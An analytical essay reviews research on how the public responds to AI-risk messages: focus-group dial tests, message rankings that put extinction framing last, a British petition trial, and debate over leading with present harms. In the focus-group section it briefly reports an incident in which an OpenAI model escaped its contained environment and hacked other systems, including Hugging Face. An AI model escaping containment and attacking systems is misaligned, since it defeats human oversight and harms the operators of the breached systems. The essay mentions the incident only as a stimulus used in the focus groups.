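People may support rules that could help prevent a catastrophe even if they don't fear one. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held separately for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. Participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of worrying incidents, a "kill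 switch" for emergencies and stronger export controls on AI chips.

The summary doesn't include the number of participants or the name of a sponsor. Focus groups are usually small, and people in them influence each other, so these findings can suggest which arguments work but not how many Americans agree. People may also support some of the six policies for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Someone may want to restrict chip exports only because of China, and another of the policies would give citizens more say over data centres. But the finding fits the national surveys, in which many people who are optimistic about AI still want more regulation.

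### Willingness to act

The best-known evidence against extinction messages is in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which argues that the public must put pressure on governments to regulate AI. Two of its authors work at the Seismic Foundation. In October 2025 the team tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

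Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four of the messages, selected at random, and chose which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition, and which would make them least likely to act. On average, each person saw each message about three times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly.

The framing about jobs scored best overall, followed by the one about children. The existential risk framing scored worst, and came last or second to last in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, where it came fourth of six.

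This ranking doesn't show that extinction messages fail to motivate people, because there was no control group and people only compared the messages with each other. If four messages would raise the share of people willing to sign a petition by 12, 11, 10 and 9 percentage points, people who compared them carefully would consistently choose the last as the weakest, even though it works nearly as well as the others.

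Three messages are also a small sample for each theme. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one message about an AI therapist. Without it, the theme would have averaged zero, meaning people chose the other two messages as best about as often as worst. Different extinction messages might also have scored better, though probably not well enough to overtake jobs.

What people say would make them act is also a weak guide to what they do. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, almost 43% of all respondents said they were willing to sign a petition, but only about 3% signed it on Change.org. Concern about jobs may not lead to political action either. In focus groups reported by Trippenbach and colleagues, participants cared deeply about their work but often saw retraining as their own responsibility rather than a reason to act politically.

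In a March 2026 trial, Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. On an index of this willingness, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The results appear in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a technology founder.

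The index, as the post presents it, doesn't show how many more people each text persuaded to act. The share of people who signed could have been 20 percentage points higher for the text on environmental harms than for the one on extinction, or only 5 points higher. Social Change Lab planned to have eight groups in each country, according to its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. If the trial kept that design, each group had about 430 people. With a quarter of people signing, a gap of less than about 6 points between two groups could be due to chance.

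The post is also not fully reliable about other people's research. It credits three psychological barriers to Trippenbach and colleagues, but one of them, that stories need a hero and a victim, isn't among the three in their paper. Still, extinction came last in both tests, which used different methods in different countries, so the result is more credible than it would be from either test alone. The results are less consistent about what works best. Jobs came first in the American test, which didn't include the environment, but well behind the environment in the British one.

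### Why extinction messages may not move people to act

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People push away reminders of their own death. They also underestimate exponential growth, so a warning that AI could improve itself very quickly sounds unrealistic. And they respond more to things they can relate to their own lives, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these effects apply to AI.

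Avoidance of death can't be the whole explanation. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern mass death, but they did better than messages about existential risk, especially among the oldest respondents and Trump voters.

The lack of personal experience is a more plausible explanation. Trippenbach and colleagues note that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about a nuclear war, did affect public opinion. They argue that this doesn't undermine their case, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, extinction messages could become more effective once people have seen AI do something alarming.

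The Engagious focus groups give some support to this idea. In July, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because the heads of AI companies did. In August, they heard that an OpenAI model had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it and hacked other systems, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most hadn't known about the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that it made a catastrophe seem much more plausible.

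This comparison isn't a proper experiment, because the August script changed in other ways. It added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. The sessions were also on different dates, so other news may have had an effect.

In the British trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This could explain why people go to meetings about a local data centre, since they have a company to be angry with and a decision they can try to block. But the finding is a correlation, and people already inclined to act may have been quicker to get angry.

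### Who delivers the warning

Whether the messenger was a scientist or a journalist made little difference. Brodeur and colleagues randomly attributed the same environmental claims to one or the other. The messenger clearly affected only one of the many outcomes they measured, whether people preferred a fridge with AI. The text on energy costs raised support for regulation by 7.6 points when it came from a scientist and by roughly 3 from a journalist, but chance could explain that gap.

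Messengers with a stake in AI may have a different effect. Warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals in the July focus groups but not to conservatives. That fits the widening gap between liberals and conservatives in national polls, though it doesn't prove that the warnings caused it. Engagious didn't test the same warning from other messengers, so conservatives may have found the warning itself implausible.

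Party labels could matter more than either. Battiston and colleagues avoided them by attributing statements to an invented politician with no named party. The statements weakened existing opinions, with the pessimistic one raising concern about job losses mostly among people who had started out optimistic. Real politicians belong to parties, and Americans' views of how the government handles AI already depend heavily on who is president. If Trump and a leading Democrat gave the same speech about extinction, their supporters would probably react to it very differently, so the calm reaction to an invented politician may not last once the parties take opposing positions.

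Every statement by the invented politician combined a prediction about AI with a promise of policies to match, so the experiment can't show which of the two made people want intervention. The distinction matters for trust in government, because hearing that AI could kill everyone might make people expect more from the government and so trust it less, while hearing that officials are already testing dangerous systems might make them trust it more.

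None of the experiments in this section reports an effect on trust in government. Battiston and colleagues asked about trust at the end of their survey but don't report whether the statements changed it. The focus groups suggest how trust could affect people's reactions. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them incompetently, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Explaining who would check AI systems, and how, may persuade people like these more than further warnings about the risk.

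### Whether the message tests contradict the polls

The low scores for extinction messages don't contradict polls in which most Americans are concerned about AI threatening human survival. The polls measure how many people already have a concern, while the message tests measure what would move them to act. Extinction could be the most common reason people give for opposing advanced AI, and many of those people could still choose a message about their children as the one most likely to make them write to Congress.

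The German survey and the 2023 American survey in the previous section suggest that fear of AI is connected with what people want from governments. Neither survey shows that a campaign about extinction would make more people afraid.

The rise in concern by September 2026 is consistent with the test results, because the tests took place in October 2025 and March 2026, before the September warnings and before the Hugging Face incident became widely known. People who hear about real events for weeks may also react differently from people who read a sentence in a survey. If researchers repeated the American test with the same 18 messages and extinction ranked higher, that would be good evidence that events had made it a better message.

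There is little evidence that years of extinction warnings have made people less worried. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites surveys by the Seismic Foundation in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that such concern was holding steady at around 60% in various polls. The figures probably come from different questions, and neither shows how the warnings affected concern.

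Two tests ranked extinction messages last, but neither is known to have found that such a message made people less willing to act, or less supportive of regulation, than no message at all. That finding would be a real contradiction.

### Whether to talk about extinction at all

Some critics want less talk of extinction because they think it distracts from harms that AI is already causing. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article, quotes the editorial and disputes it. Hoes and Gilardi's results weaken this objection as it applies to the public. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes further, arguing that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false.

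Headlines that people read once in a survey don't support so strong a conclusion. Even if individual readers can worry about extinction and other subjects at once, extinction could crowd out the other subjects in newspapers, which have limited space, and in parliaments, which have limited time. Gilardi himself drew a more modest lesson, telling the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

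Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that AI companies avoid regulation by flooding public debate with possible future risks, much as cigarette companies responded to evidence that smoking was harmful by calling for more research. If this strategy worked on the public, people who fear extinction should be less interested in regulating AI, but surveys show that they are more interested. It could still work on politicians, who might set up a committee on future dangers without regulating present products.

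Other people who take extinction seriously want campaigns to lead with nearer harms. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that anger over these harms could produce rules that also reduce the risk of extinction. A law passed in response to suicides linked to chatbots might require safety testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would be useful against more dangerous systems. The LessWrong post on extinction messages gives a British precedent. The death of the teenager Molly Russell drew attention to harmful content on Instagram, and the Online Safety Act that followed covered far more than that.

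The weakness of this plan is that politicians might settle for age limits or parental controls, as Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge. Those measures would satisfy worried parents but do nothing about the risk of extinction. Campaigners who had never mentioned that risk would then struggle to explain why the measures weren't enough.

Engagious recommends a sequence that avoids this problem. It starts with present harms such as job losses and harm to children, moves to a real incident and then to possible catastrophes, and ends with specific rules. The sequence did well with both liberals and conservatives in the focus groups, but Engagious doesn't report testing it against a script that opened with extinction, so the order may not matter.

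The best message also depends on the audience. Even the post that argues against leading with extinction says that ControlAI, a campaign group, used the risk to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. A legislator can act on a warning by drafting a bill or questioning a minister, but most voters have no obvious next step. The message tests covered only the general public, so their results are not a reason to stop talking to politicians about extinction.
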